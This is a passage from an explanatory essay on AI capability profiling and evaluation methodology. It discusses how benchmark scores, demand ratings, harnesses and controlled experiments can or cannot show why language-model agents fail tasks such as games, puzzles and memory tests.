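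The six most useful ratings are calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability, formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. Predictions that use only these six score 0.027 lower on familiar tasks and 0.005 lower on new benchmarks, so someone who only wants forecasts could drop the other 13. Those 13 may still affect the models' success, because demands tend to occur together and the six can therefore stand in for the rest. Some scales, such as spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, also matter little on average because few items in the battery demand them.

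The most useful ratings also differ between model families. Logical reasoning ranks second for the Llama models but is not in the top ten for the DeepSeek distillations. This is likely because the distillations learned from a reasoning model and can meet most of the battery's reasoning demands, so those demands no longer distinguish the tasks they pass from the tasks they fail. Zhou and colleagues see these differences as a reason to keep the full set of ratings, because a selection that suits today's models and benchmarks may not suit the next ones.

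### Predicting from the capability profile

The random forests learn from the item ratings and the model's results, and never use the model's capability levels. The 0.838 is therefore evidence that the demand ratings are informative, but only indirect evidence that the capability profiles are.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a simple formula that does use the levels. For each scale, it turns the model's margin into a chance of success with the logistic curve. It then combines the 18 chances with a value for how easy the item is to guess:

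prediction = (average of chance^r)^(1/r)

With *r* = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As *r* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and for strongly negative values it approaches the lowest chance, as in a strict bottleneck. Of the three reported values of *r*, 0.25 did best, with an average AUROC of 0.757. The ordinary mean reached 0.741 and the geometric mean 0.738. These scores are too close to settle how far strengths make up for weaknesses.

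The best result is only 0.028 above the single difficulty rating on familiar tasks, while the random forests with all the ratings are 0.109 above it. The advantage is larger for GPT-4o (0.826 against 0.768) than for o1 (0.734 against 0.706). The levels also come from the same battery of items, which if anything favours the profile.

The formula is crude because it weights every scale equally, even those on which the item demands nothing. A better rule might predict more accurately from the same levels. On familiar tasks, logistic regression, which adds up the ratings with fixed weights for each model, reached 0.801, while the random forests reached 0.838. This gap is consistent with demands interacting, for instance through bottlenecks, but random forests can also capture the uneven effect of a single demand.

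None of these comparisons shows how much the differences between the models' profiles matter. A direct test would be to apply one model's predictor to another model with a similar overall score, such as Llama-3.1-405B's predictor to GPT-4o. If it predicted which items GPT-4o gets right as well as GPT-4o's own predictor does, the two models would hardly need separate profiles for this battery. A clearly worse result would show that knowing a model's particular strengths and weaknesses is useful.

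### Matching models to work

Prunty and colleagues used their profiles to choose a model for a particular kind of work. They surveyed employees in six occupational domains, from warehouses to customer service, and kept 410 of 539 responses after quality checks. Each employee chose the five most important of 18 work activities, such as problem solving, coding or building rapport. For each activity, they imagined building a "robot helper", picked the five capabilities it would need most and divided 100 points among them.

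The average points became weights that add up to one for each activity. A model's suitability for the activity is the weighted average of its capability levels:

suitability = sum of (weight × level)

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, with scores between about 4.1 and 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash came second, with scores between 3.3 and 4.1, and the other four models scored between 1.7 and 3.4. These two models also had the highest accuracies on the test battery, so an organisation choosing the best model for any of the activities could have picked the one with the highest overall score without using the profiles.

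The main reason is that employees weighted the capabilities similarly for very different activities. Planning, language and three kinds of memory (semantic, working and procedural) received the most points for almost every activity. Apart from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models differ little in semantic memory, but they differ much more in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro is almost two levels ahead of the next model. If planning has a weight of 20%, this gap alone adds almost 0.4 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead.

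Merging the capabilities probably strengthened the effect. Planning and procedural memory are in the same merged group, so they get the same estimated level. Working memory gets the level estimated for information integration and control. Three of the five most important capabilities therefore rely on just two estimates, and the two Gemini 3 models are well ahead on both.

The ranking did change for social activities, which put more weight on language and social cognition. For building rapport, GPT-4o-mini ranked third with a score of about 3.4. By overall accuracy it would have ranked fifth, behind o4-mini and GPT-5-nano. An organisation choosing among the cheaper models might therefore choose differently with the profiles than without them.

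Prunty and colleagues also varied how far a strength can make up for a weakness in the suitability score. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first on 17 of the 18 activities under every setting, and lost first place in administrative work under the setting that let strengths compensate most. Most of the other changes in rank were between models with similar profiles.

The study could hardly have shown the main advantage of a profile, because the employees rated how important each capability is, not how much of it the work demands. If answering routine enquiries depends mostly on language but requires only level 2, the weighted average still favours a model at level 5 over one at level 4, although both are well above the required level and the second may be cheaper. The model that ranks first for an activity may also still fall short of what the work requires. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their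 scores are not probabilities of success, and propose rating workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the test items.

The employees may also have overlooked capabilities that people use without noticing. They rarely chose object permanence, metacognition or spatial reasoning, and the six models are weakest at object permanence. The researchers did not observe any model doing the work, so they don't know whether GPT-4o-mini really is better than o4-mini at building rapport.

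## Why a low score on memory tasks need not mean weak memory

A company choosing between models mainly needs to know whether each one will fail at its tasks, but a developer who wants to improve a model also needs to know why it fails. Profiles seem to answer both questions. Ying and colleagues, for example, call AI GameStore a "diagnostic tool for identifying missing capabilities" and conclude from low group averages that memory, planning and world-model learning are the biggest bottlenecks for the models they tested in early 2026. Getting from a low average to a missing capability takes several assumptions. For memory, the full argument is:

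1. The agent scores low on items that raters marked as demanding memory.
2. Those items really do demand memory.
3. The agent has to meet this demand in the way a person would.
4. No other demand caused the failures.
5. The harness lets the agent use the memory it has.
6. Therefore, weak memory explains the failures.

The test results support only the statement about scores, and the ratings give some support to the claim that the items demand memory. Evaluators seldom check the other premises. If any premise is false, the low score is not good evidence of weak memory, though the agent's memory may still be weak.

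### Failures that are not the agent's fault

A low score on memory tasks points to weak memory only if the agent does better on similar tasks that don't demand memory. An agent that does equally badly on everything has no particular problem with memory.

Faulty tasks can also lower a score. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and repaired or removed 480 of them. In 141 of those 480, the main fault was that the hidden tests required something the instructions never mentioned. In one task, two agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". Anyone profiling the agents with the original benchmark would have counted these failures as evidence that they were weak in the capabilities the task demands.

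Such faults matter more as agents improve, because once an agent solves nearly every sound item, most of its remaining failures are on faulty ones. AI GameStore is partly protected because people played all the games, and an unwinnable one would have stood out. Prunty and colleagues did not test people on their battery, so they have no comparable check.

### Do the items demand memory?

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence for this, including content validity, which a test has if its tasks represent all the important aspects of the thing being measured. AI GameStore's episodes are so short that even a sound argument from its scores could not show that an agent would forget yesterday's conversation.

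Scores on a test should also correlate with scores on other tests of the same capability, and correlate less with scores on tests of unrelated capabilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls these two requirements convergent and discriminant validity. Ying and colleagues did not report such correlations for their group averages.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers a model with very high reasoning scores and very low working-memory scores. Theories of human ability predict that the two are correlated, so the memory test may be bad, the theory may not apply to language models, or both. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because researchers have only begun to develop good methods for validating AI benchmarks. On this view, a surprisingly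 low memory score is first a reason to examine the memory test.

The ratings can also miss memory demands. Under AI GameStore's rubric, a puzzle like Water Sort would get a memory rating of 0, because the player can see all the tubes. But a player who plans a sequence of twelve pours must remember that sequence, which is not shown on the screen, while carrying it out.

Remembering a plan between moves is easy for most people, but it can be hard for a model in AI GameStore's harness, which carries over little from earlier rounds except the scratchpad. In a puzzle about pouring between tubes, a model that plans twelve pours but writes down only the next two will have lost the other ten by the time it needs them. It then has to make a new plan from the current state of the tubes, and if its plans keep changing, it may undo its own moves.

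The prompt tells the model to put its plan in the scratchpad, so a model that takes good notes can avoid this problem. One that takes poor notes might forget its plan and lose the game. Since the game has a memory rating of 0, the loss would lower the model's planning average but not its memory average. The memory group can therefore miss memory failures and include failures with other causes.

The game doesn't strictly require memory, because a player can always work out the next pour from the tubes. But this means only that some player could win without memory, and the agent being tested may not be able to. Ying and colleagues are right that their ratings are independent of any player if the ratings describe what the game strictly requires, but diagnosing an agent requires knowing whether that agent can win without memory.

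### Other routes to the same result

Even accurate ratings describe only what a task demands of people. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system may get the same result in another way and give coding as an example. Human programmers rely heavily on planning and procedural memory, while AI systems often succeed by statistical pattern matching.

Suppose an agent passes a programming item with a planning demand of 4 because it has seen many similar programs, then fails an item with the same planning demand that uses an unfamiliar programming library. Both results are weak evidence about whether the agent can plan, because it was matching patterns each time and had no pattern to match for the second item.

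Some categories of human cognition may suit machines less well than others. In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues wrote that "reasoning" and "comprehension" are meaningful for machines but that "working memory" and "processing speed" are "not very insightful for AI systems". Prunty co-wrote that preprint and also worked on the workplace profiles, which include working memory. The two projects therefore differ on whether it is useful to say that a model has weak working memory.

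One defence of human-based ratings is that they concern results. If an agent looks up a card's position in its notes and picks the right card, it has met the game's memory demand, however a human player would have done it. This defence works well when the agent succeeds but is less helpful when it fails, because a developer then needs to know whether the agent misread the card, wrote down the wrong position or never consulted its notes.

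ADeLe's atypicality scale gives evaluators a more practical way to check for pattern matching. If an agent fails unfamiliar items more often than familiar ones with the same planning demand, they have a reason to suspect it. Prunty and colleagues also point out that their suitability formula can let strengths make up for weaknesses, which makes its scores less sensitive to differences in strategy, though the formula can't identify which strategy an agent used.

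Prunty and colleagues concede that their framework cannot solve the problem by itself. They propose comparing its forecasts with how AI systems perform in real work. This would show where human-based ratings lead to wrong forecasts, but an agent could still approach tasks in an unexpected way and happen to fail the same ones.

### Other causes of failure

A player who misses the target in Angry Birds may have misjudged the physics, misread the screen or pressed the keys badly. Ying and colleagues use this example to explain why scores alone cannot separate skills, and they recommend adapting measurement layouts or ADeLe to games. These methods would help with cases like the agent whose poor planning lowered its memory average, but they can attribute failures only to capabilities that raters included in their ratings.

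Causes outside the list are hard to notice. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that irrelevant factors can raise scores as well as lower them. A model might lose points on a memory test because of confusing instructions and gain as many because it has seen some of the answers, so its score would look normal.

A model may score low because it misunderstands the task, and this has already led to a mistaken conclusion about memory. In the *n*-back test, a common measure of human working memory, the test-taker sees letters one at a time and decides whether each matches the one *n* steps earlier. In 2024, Gong and colleagues gave the test to GPT-3.5. Its performance fell sharply between 1-back and 3-back, and the researchers concluded that the model had a working-memory capacity of about three, similar to that of humans.

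Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, tested several models on the same letter sequences. Each model had to name the earlier letter it was using for the comparison, which showed which task it was doing. The table gives the share of correct letters for three of the models, all now old.

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
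| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen's low scores may not mean that it has a tiny memory. When Hu and Lewis asked it to do the 2-back task, it almost always named the letter from one step earlier instead of two, so it was doing the 1-back task nearly perfectly. It also failed to give two correct answers in a row in ten short practice rounds with feedback. Hu and Lewis point out that if a person made such systematic errors, we would conclude that they had misunderstood the instructions.

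GPT-3.5 belongs to a middle group of models that tended to start with the right task and then drift towards another. Gemma 2 27B, from the same group, switched from mostly 2-back to mostly 1-back answers about halfway through the sequence. The drift became more likely as 1-back errors built up in the conversation, which suggests that the model was copying its own mistakes.

Hu and Lewis conclude only that misunderstanding and drift explain at least part of the poor results. They are right to be cautious, because maintaining a goal could itself count as a kind of memory. Llama, which did understand the task, also got worse as *n* increased, and named the right letter only 57% of the time at 10-back. That looks much more like a memory limit than Qwen's 9% at 2-back does.

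A profiler could add a scale for how easy the instructions are to misunderstand, which would be useful, but evaluators would first have to think of it. Gong and colleagues' scores fell as the memory demand rose, as they would have if memory were the problem, so evaluators could not have told from the scores that such a scale was missing.

### What the harness supplies or withholds

A harness can make up for a model's weaknesses. For example, tracking software can compensate for weak object permanence. Prunty and colleagues add that tools with clear descriptions reduce the model's need to work out which actions are possible. A harness can also remove information the model needs. AI GameStore's harness, for instance, removes old screenshots that the model could have used. A low memory score may therefore be due to the model, the harness or the combination of the two.

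*MedicalHarness* separates these possibilities by dividing the variation in scores into four parts: differences between models, differences between harnesses, interactions between the two, and differences between repeated runs. Interactions are the hardest to handle in profiling. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that harness effects on success rates occur in particular pairings and change direction with the model, so evaluators can't correct for a harness by adding the same number of points to every model's score.

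How much work the harness does also affects which failures a score can reveal. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three settings for a task in which agents process records and have to decide whether to retry or skip when a fault occurs:

- When the harness handles every important step, the differences between models disappear.
- When the model handles everything, including copying out the cleaned records, a weak model's low score may mean that it decided badly or that it failed at the copying.
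- When the harness does the mechanical work and the model only makes the decision, evaluators can tell the two failures apart.

A profiler who had only the scores from the setting where the model does everything might attribute a copying failure to poor judgement.

There is also evidence that harnesses often matter less than models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a benchmark on which five harnesses with the same model differed by 4.9 points, while twelve models with the same harness differed by 16.8. In the paper's own tests with open-weight models, the harness affected cost more than accuracy. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses and found mixed evidence on whether better models depend less on their harness. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses on one measure of success (a rank correlation of −0.73), but not in how often they earned full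 credit (+0.16).

These results are evidence against blaming the harness for every failure. They are weaker evidence about memory, because small differences between general-purpose harnesses don't show what happens when a harness removes everything older than a second except the model's notes. Connecting a harness badly to the benchmark can also lower scores sharply. In another comparison that *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

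Profilers can avoid much of the difficulty by stating what a profile describes. Prunty and colleagues do this by limiting their profiles to base models. Ying and colleagues score models in one particular harness, which they encourage others to replace. Someone who wants to use that exact combination of model and harness may only need to know that the agent remembers poorly. A developer also has to decide whether to retrain the model or give it a better notebook, and needs more than the score to do so.

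### Describing, predicting and explaining

People use profiles to support three claims: that an agent's failures cluster on items that require memory, that it will probably fail a new item of this kind, and that weak memory caused a particular failure. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it. The first two can be true when the third is false, as the following example shows.

Suppose an agent plays 40 games. In half of them, the view is fixed and it needs no memory. In the other half, the view scrolls as the character moves, so the agent has to remember what has gone off the screen.

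| | Games | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed view, no memory demand | 20 | 16 |
| Scrolling view, memory demand | 20 | 4 |

The agent's notes are accurate and complete. Its problem is losing track of its own position whenever the view scrolls. None of the ratings covers scrolling.

The description is correct, since 16 of the 20 losses are on games that demand memory. The memory ratings also predict results well. A forecaster who knows only these ratings would predict an 80% chance of winning each game without a memory demand and a 20% chance of winning each of the others. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated for the 40 games, and their AUROC is 0.80, a little below the average of 0.84 that Zhou and colleagues' best predictors reached on familiar tasks. The forecasts would be just as good on new games, as long as the games that demand memory were still the ones that scroll.

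But memory caused none of the losses, so improving the agent's memory would not help. The mistake would show only on games that need memory or scroll, but not both. The forecast would be 20% for a card-matching game with a fixed view, where the agent would win about 80% of the time, and 80% for a scrolling race that needs no memory, where it would win about 20%.

Explaining a single failure is difficult even if the general diagnosis is right. Suppose the agent wins 20% of the memory games instead of 80% solely because its memory is weak, and that better memory would never turn a win into a loss. Out of 100 memory games, it loses 80, and it would still lose 20 of those with a perfect memory. Weak memory therefore made the difference in 60 of the 80 losses, but the profile can't identify which 60.

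### Is "the demand exceeds the level" an explanation?

Zhou and colleagues write in the preprint that comparing the levels in an agent's profile with an item's demands allows "*causal* explanation and prediction". On this view, an agent with a planning level of 2 fails a timetable task with a planning demand of 4 because its planning level is too low.

This is a better explanation than saying that the agent failed because the item was hard. Raters judge the demand without looking at the agent's answer, and evaluators can estimate the agent's level from other items, so the explanation doesn't simply restate the failure. The explanation also makes other causes unlikely, such as weak language in the timetable case. Failures also tend to become more common as demands rise, as we would expect if the demands caused them.

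The explanation also supports claims about how a model's results would change if its ability were different. In the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues consider DeepSeek's 14B distillation, which has a level of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. A typical GSM8K item has a demand of 2. They argue that lowering the model's level to 3 would hardly affect its GSM8K results, while lowering it to 1 would affect them greatly.

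These predictions come from the success curve, and the size of the predicted changes depends on the curve's slope. With a slope of 1, going from level 4.5 to level 3 would reduce the chance of success on such an item from 92% to 73%. With a slope of 3, it would fall only from nearly 100% to 95%. Zhou and colleagues did not test these predictions by lowering the model's quantitative reasoning and measuring its performance again.

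The main difficulty is that a level only summarises an agent's successes and failures on other items. The explanation of the failed timetable therefore means only that the agent usually fails items like this one. Similarly, saying that a glass broke because glass is fragile is informative, since many other things would have survived the fall, but it doesn't describe what happened inside the glass. The explanation of the agent's failure also depends on having grouped the items correctly. In the scrolling example, an evaluator could estimate a low memory level and correctly observe that the demands exceed it, and the explanation would still be wrong. If games with higher memory demands also scrolled more, failures would even rise smoothly with the memory rating.

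Freiesleben describes a standard for causal claims, defended by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, under which a test measures a capability only if the capability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can currently show this for language models. Researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, not for anything as broad as reasoning. A capability defined as a pattern of behaviour doesn't meet this standard either, because doing badly on some memory tests does not cause a model to do badly on others.

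Freiesleben prefers an older account, from Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, in which a capability gets its meaning from its relations to other capabilities and to test results. If memory scores relate to other scores as a good theory predicts, researchers are justified in calling what they measure "memory". This is a reasonable standard for descriptions and a useful check on predictions. But as Freiesleben accepts, agreement between the scores and the theory does not establish a cause.

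Zhou and colleagues' "insufficient planning" is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about why the agent failed. It is more specific than anything one could infer from a benchmark average, and an evaluator can test it by lowering the item's planning demand while keeping everything else the same. If the hypothesis is right, the agent should start to succeed.

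## Experiments that test which capability caused a failure

An experimenter can either lower an item's planning demand or leave the item unchanged and give the agent a plan. If either change turns failure into success and affects only planning, weak planning was at least part of the cause. The same approach works for other capabilities.

### An agent that fails in a maze

Suppose an agent wins only 20% of its games in a maze that shows just the squares around its character. The maze has several keys and locked doors, and a player who opens the doors in the wrong order gets stuck. The losses could come from weak memory, planning or perception. An experimenter tries three aids, one at a time:

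- The map is a picture of every square the agent has seen so far, in the same style as the game.
- The plan gives the order in which to open the doors, but not the way to them.
- The clearer images show the same squares as before, only larger and with more contrast.

| Weak capability | With the map | With the plan | With clearer images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Many more wins | Little change | Little change |
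| Planning | Little change | Many more wins | Little change |
| Perception | Little change | Little change | Many more wins |

The table is valid only if each aid helps with a single capability, which is hard to arrange. A plan that listed every move would help in all three cases, because the agent could follow it without remembering or working out anything. A text map taken from the game's code would also help an agent that misreads pictures. Marking the character's position on the map would help an agent that keeps good notes but loses track of where it is when the view scrolls. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the agent's memory was poor. Testing the map with and without the marker would prevent this mistake.

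An agent with two weaknesses needs both aids to solve every maze. If its memory is good enough for 40% of the mazes and its perception is good enough for 50%, independently, it solves 20% of them. The map alone raises that to 50%, the clearer images alone raise it to 40%, and both together raise it to 100%. If both capabilities fall short in every maze, neither aid helps on its own, and an experimenter who tests the aids only one at a time will wrongly rule out both weaknesses.

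Each condition also needs many games. This agent wins one game in five without any help, so a single win with the map is almost no evidence that the map helped. If an aid makes no difference, the agent may have ignored it. Asking the agent a few questions about the map would show whether it can read the map.

### Aids for perception and memory

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) describes a harness for six well-known video games, with modules that experimenters can switch on and off. For grid-based games, the perception module replaces the screenshot with a text list taken from the game's code, with entries such as "Box at (2,3)". The memory module supplies recent positions and moves, and lessons written by OpenAI's o3 about what to avoid.

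According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version, *lmgame-Bench*, evaluators can use these switches to probe distinct capabilities, though the evidence for this is narrow. The abstract also mentions a reasoning module, but the results don't compare performance with reasoning switched on and off. The experiment that switches perception and memory separately covers six models from 2024 and 2025 and only two games. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles together to merge them. The table shows the average score over three runs for the three models whose scores changed most in each game.

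| Game and model | No aid | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban: o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Sokoban: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Sokoban: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 2048: Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |
| 2048: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |
| 2048: GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

The Sokoban results are good evidence that o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were held back by misreading the screen and could plan better than their scores suggested. However, a list of coordinates may be easier to reason about than even a correctly read picture, which leaves some doubt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained most when given both aids, as an agent with two weaknesses would, but its scores varied so much between runs that this could be chance. The other three models scored zero with every combination of aids,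 so they probably lacked something that neither module supplies, such as planning.

The 2048 results are harder to interpret. The memory module raised the scores of the three weakest models by 37 to 54 points, but a player who moves at random scores about 100. These models played much worse than chance without the module and about as well as chance with it. A module that just stopped them from repeating useless moves could have had the same effect. The actual module also gives the models advice from o3, one of the two best players in the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from o3's reasoning.

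The full test of 13 models compares play with both modules to play with neither, so it can't show which module helped. Three models that can't read images played only with the modules. The other ten improved significantly with the modules in every game except Super Mario Bros. For example, o3's score rose from 106 to 647 in Candy Crush and from 8 to 16 in the courtroom game Ace Attorney.

### Keeping a model's reasoning between moves

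A similar experiment with much stronger models used *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from earlier ones. Players score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people, who can solve all the games. In March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%.

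Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called a provider adapter, keeps the model's earlier reasoning from move to move and condenses it when the conversation gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
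| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapter keeps only the model's own reasoning, so it can't supply a skill the model lacks. GPT-6 Astra must therefore be able to explore, work out rules and plan well enough for nearly all of these games, and most of its failures in the standard harness came from losing its earlier reasoning. More effort helped a good deal in the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Perhaps the model used the extra effort in the standard harness to work out again what it had lost.

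*ARC-AGI-3* lists four components that the games test: exploration, modelling (working out the rules), goal-setting, and planning and execution. The list omits memory, which an earlier report from the same foundation, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), had included. An evaluator with only the standard score and this list would have blamed one of the four components for GPT-6 Astra's failures, and would have been wrong in most cases.

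Other models show the same gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that keeping and condensing the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tripled its score. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that in the December 2026 results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with an adapter, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The difference between the two models thus fell from about 20 points to 2.5, though scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference. Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%, possibly because it takes better notes.

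This does not establish that the models have weak memories, because the standard harness discards their reasoning, and a person who had to play from a few notes might also struggle. The adapter also preserves several things at once, including what the model saw, what it concluded about the rules and what it planned to do. An experimenter could separate these by preserving only a record of what the model saw and did. Faisal describes a prize-winning paper from the same competition whose method gives a model such a record and lets it search the record with code.

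AI GameStore's harness also carries over little besides a model's notes, so its low scores for planning and world-model learning may partly come from the same memory problem. But the models Ying and colleagues tested were weaker, and may also have had trouble with the rules and the planning. Rerunning them with their reasoning preserved would show how much memory contributed to the low scores.

Changing the whole agent gives a less useful comparison. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30% to 100% when the model ran as part of NVIDIA's AVO agent system. This result doesn't show which parts of the system made up for which of the model's weaknesses.

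*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats any change in what an agent sees, such as leaving out the ARC-AGI-3 images, as a different environment, and compares agents only within the same environment. This is the right rule for ranking agents, but to find out why a particular agent fails, an experimenter has to keep the agent fixed and change the environment.

### Changing the task or the training

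Increasing *n* in the *n*-back test mainly adds to the memory demand, but the variants that students invented for 30 AI GameStore games can change more than one demand at once. In one, a cat can chase the mouse through space, which raises both the planning and the social demands. Ying and colleagues didn't test models on this variant, and a lower score on it wouldn't show which of the two demands was responsible. A pair of variants would separate the two demands better. In the first, the cat could follow a long route given in the instructions, so that the player has to plan around it without guessing its intentions. In the second, the cat could react to the mouse.

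*The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) comes closer to varying a single demand. It tests models on six kinds of simple visual question, such as counting the circles in a picture, once with flat pictures and once with three-dimensional ones. Both versions use the same problem sizes, with 100 questions of each kind. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 73.5% with flat pictures to 55.3% with three-dimensional ones, but a Qwen model's rose from 39.8% to 44.5%.

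Questions about numbered shapes account for almost three quarters of GPT-5 mini's drop. Its accuracy on these questions fell from 98% to 19%, perhaps because the numbers are harder to read on solid objects. Qwen's accuracy at counting circles rose from 78% to 92%. A rater would probably give the three-dimensional pictures a higher perception demand, yet they made the test harder for GPT-5 mini and slightly easier for Qwen. Even a change that seems to raise only one demand can alter several things about the pictures.

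Experimenters can also try to change the capability itself by training the model. *LMGAME-BENCH* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on an easy version of Sokoban. Afterwards, the model's success rate on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, rose from 17.9% to 32.7% in a one-dimensional version and from 9.0% to 29.5% in a two-dimensional one. On school mathematics it stayed at about 89%. Success on a text version of Blocksworld also barely changed, going from 64.7% to 64.1%, so the training may have taught the model to handle grids more than to plan.

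### A direct test of world-model learning

Another approach is to design a test around a single capability, so that less has to be separated afterwards. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, did this for world-model learning. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, consists of 43 small grid worlds, including simple arcade games and simulations of growing plants. The player first explores a world without any goal or score, and can reset it at any time. One of three tests follows:

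- In the prediction test, the player watches a partly hidden sequence and chooses the missing part of the last picture from six options.
- In the change test, one rule changes at some point, and the player has to notice when.
- In the planning test, the player has to bring part of the grid into a given state.

This design rules out some other explanations for a failure. The models receive the grid as text, so they don't have to interpret a picture. They also see their full history of moves and observations at every step, so poor note-taking can't cause the failure. Since all three tests use the same worlds, a model that fails only the planning tests has probably learned the rules but can't plan with them.

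Five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse than the human baseline in every world and on every type of test. Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people, had 20 of them attempt each problem, and used the 80th percentile as the baseline. Each model had one attempt. The models therefore did worse than a good human player, but not necessarily worse than a typical one.

The models also explored differently from people, who reset every world at least once. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much the same actions as before, which is a sensible way to check a suspected rule. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, their actions before and after a reset scored 0.64, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. The models often stuck to a rule after noticing evidence against it.

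Warrier and colleagues point out that this is only an association, and that establishing a cause would take experiments that intervene. One such experiment would give a model the record of a good human player's exploration and have it take only the test. If the model then did as well as people, its own exploration had caused the earlier failures. If it still failed, it was drawing the wrong conclusions from good evidence.

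### Labelling failed attempts

Reading the record of a failed attempt to find where it went wrong takes fewer runs than any of these experiments. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 125 types of spatial puzzle that players solve by clicking and dragging on a web page. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, compared with 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 65.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.9% for Gemini 4 Argon.

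Ding and colleagues assigned one root cause to each of 380 failures by these three models. They attributed 57.1% to perception, 35.5% to reasoning and 7.4% to interaction with the page. Perception errors caused 85 of 129 failures even on puzzles that give feedback by showing a new screenshot after every action. There was no category for memory, although some puzzles require the player to follow objects through as many as 16 frames. If a model failed because it forgot where an object had been, the failure would have to be counted in one of the other three categories.

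A model's written reasoning is also unreliable evidence of what caused a failure. In a separate analysis, Ding and colleagues examined 293 failures by three open-weight models whose full reasoning they could read. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the records, and one of the researchers checked 50 of them and agreed with 92% of the labels. In 68% of the failures, the decisive wrong belief appeared within the first two steps. In 74%, the model later reported a detail that was not in the screenshot, which made the screenshot seem to fit its belief. Someone who read only the later part of such a record would see a perception error, although the false detail resulted from the earlier mistake.

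The label also doesn't show what would have prevented the failure. When Ding and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting, its failure rate fell from 32.8% to 16.8%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved more, from solving 29.6% of puzzles to solving 74.4%. Even if misreading the screen is the most common error, more reasoning might help this much because the models use the extra time to look at the picture again. In that case, perception failed first, but better reasoning could have caught the error.

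Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found an even larger share of perception failures. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer easily, and 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception. This figure appears to count answers by question category rather than by what went wrong in each attempt. It therefore depends on how many visual questions the exam contains and how the questions were chosen. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

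Kelly and colleagues tried to make each original question test a single ability, so that a failure would show which ability was lacking. But one of their questions asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, and a model could fail it by misjudging a colour, misreading a word or picking the wrong letter. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. This is better evidence of a perception problem, because it is what one would expect if the models had misread the picture and never corrected the error.

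The exam also shows why a single attempt is a poor basis for diagnosing a failure. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer all four questions in a related family correctly every time. Some of their failures must therefore come from using an ability inconsistently rather than lacking it.

A second question about the same picture can help check whether a failure has been attributed to the right capability. *Do You See Me* (2025) pairs a reasoning problem with a plain question about what the picture shows. In one example, a model counted seven dots in certain boxes instead of four, and it made the same kind of error in the reasoning problem. Together, the two errors are stronger evidence of misperception than the failed reasoning problem alone. An experimenter could also supply the correct count and check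 whether the model then solves the problem.

### Narrow tests and rich games

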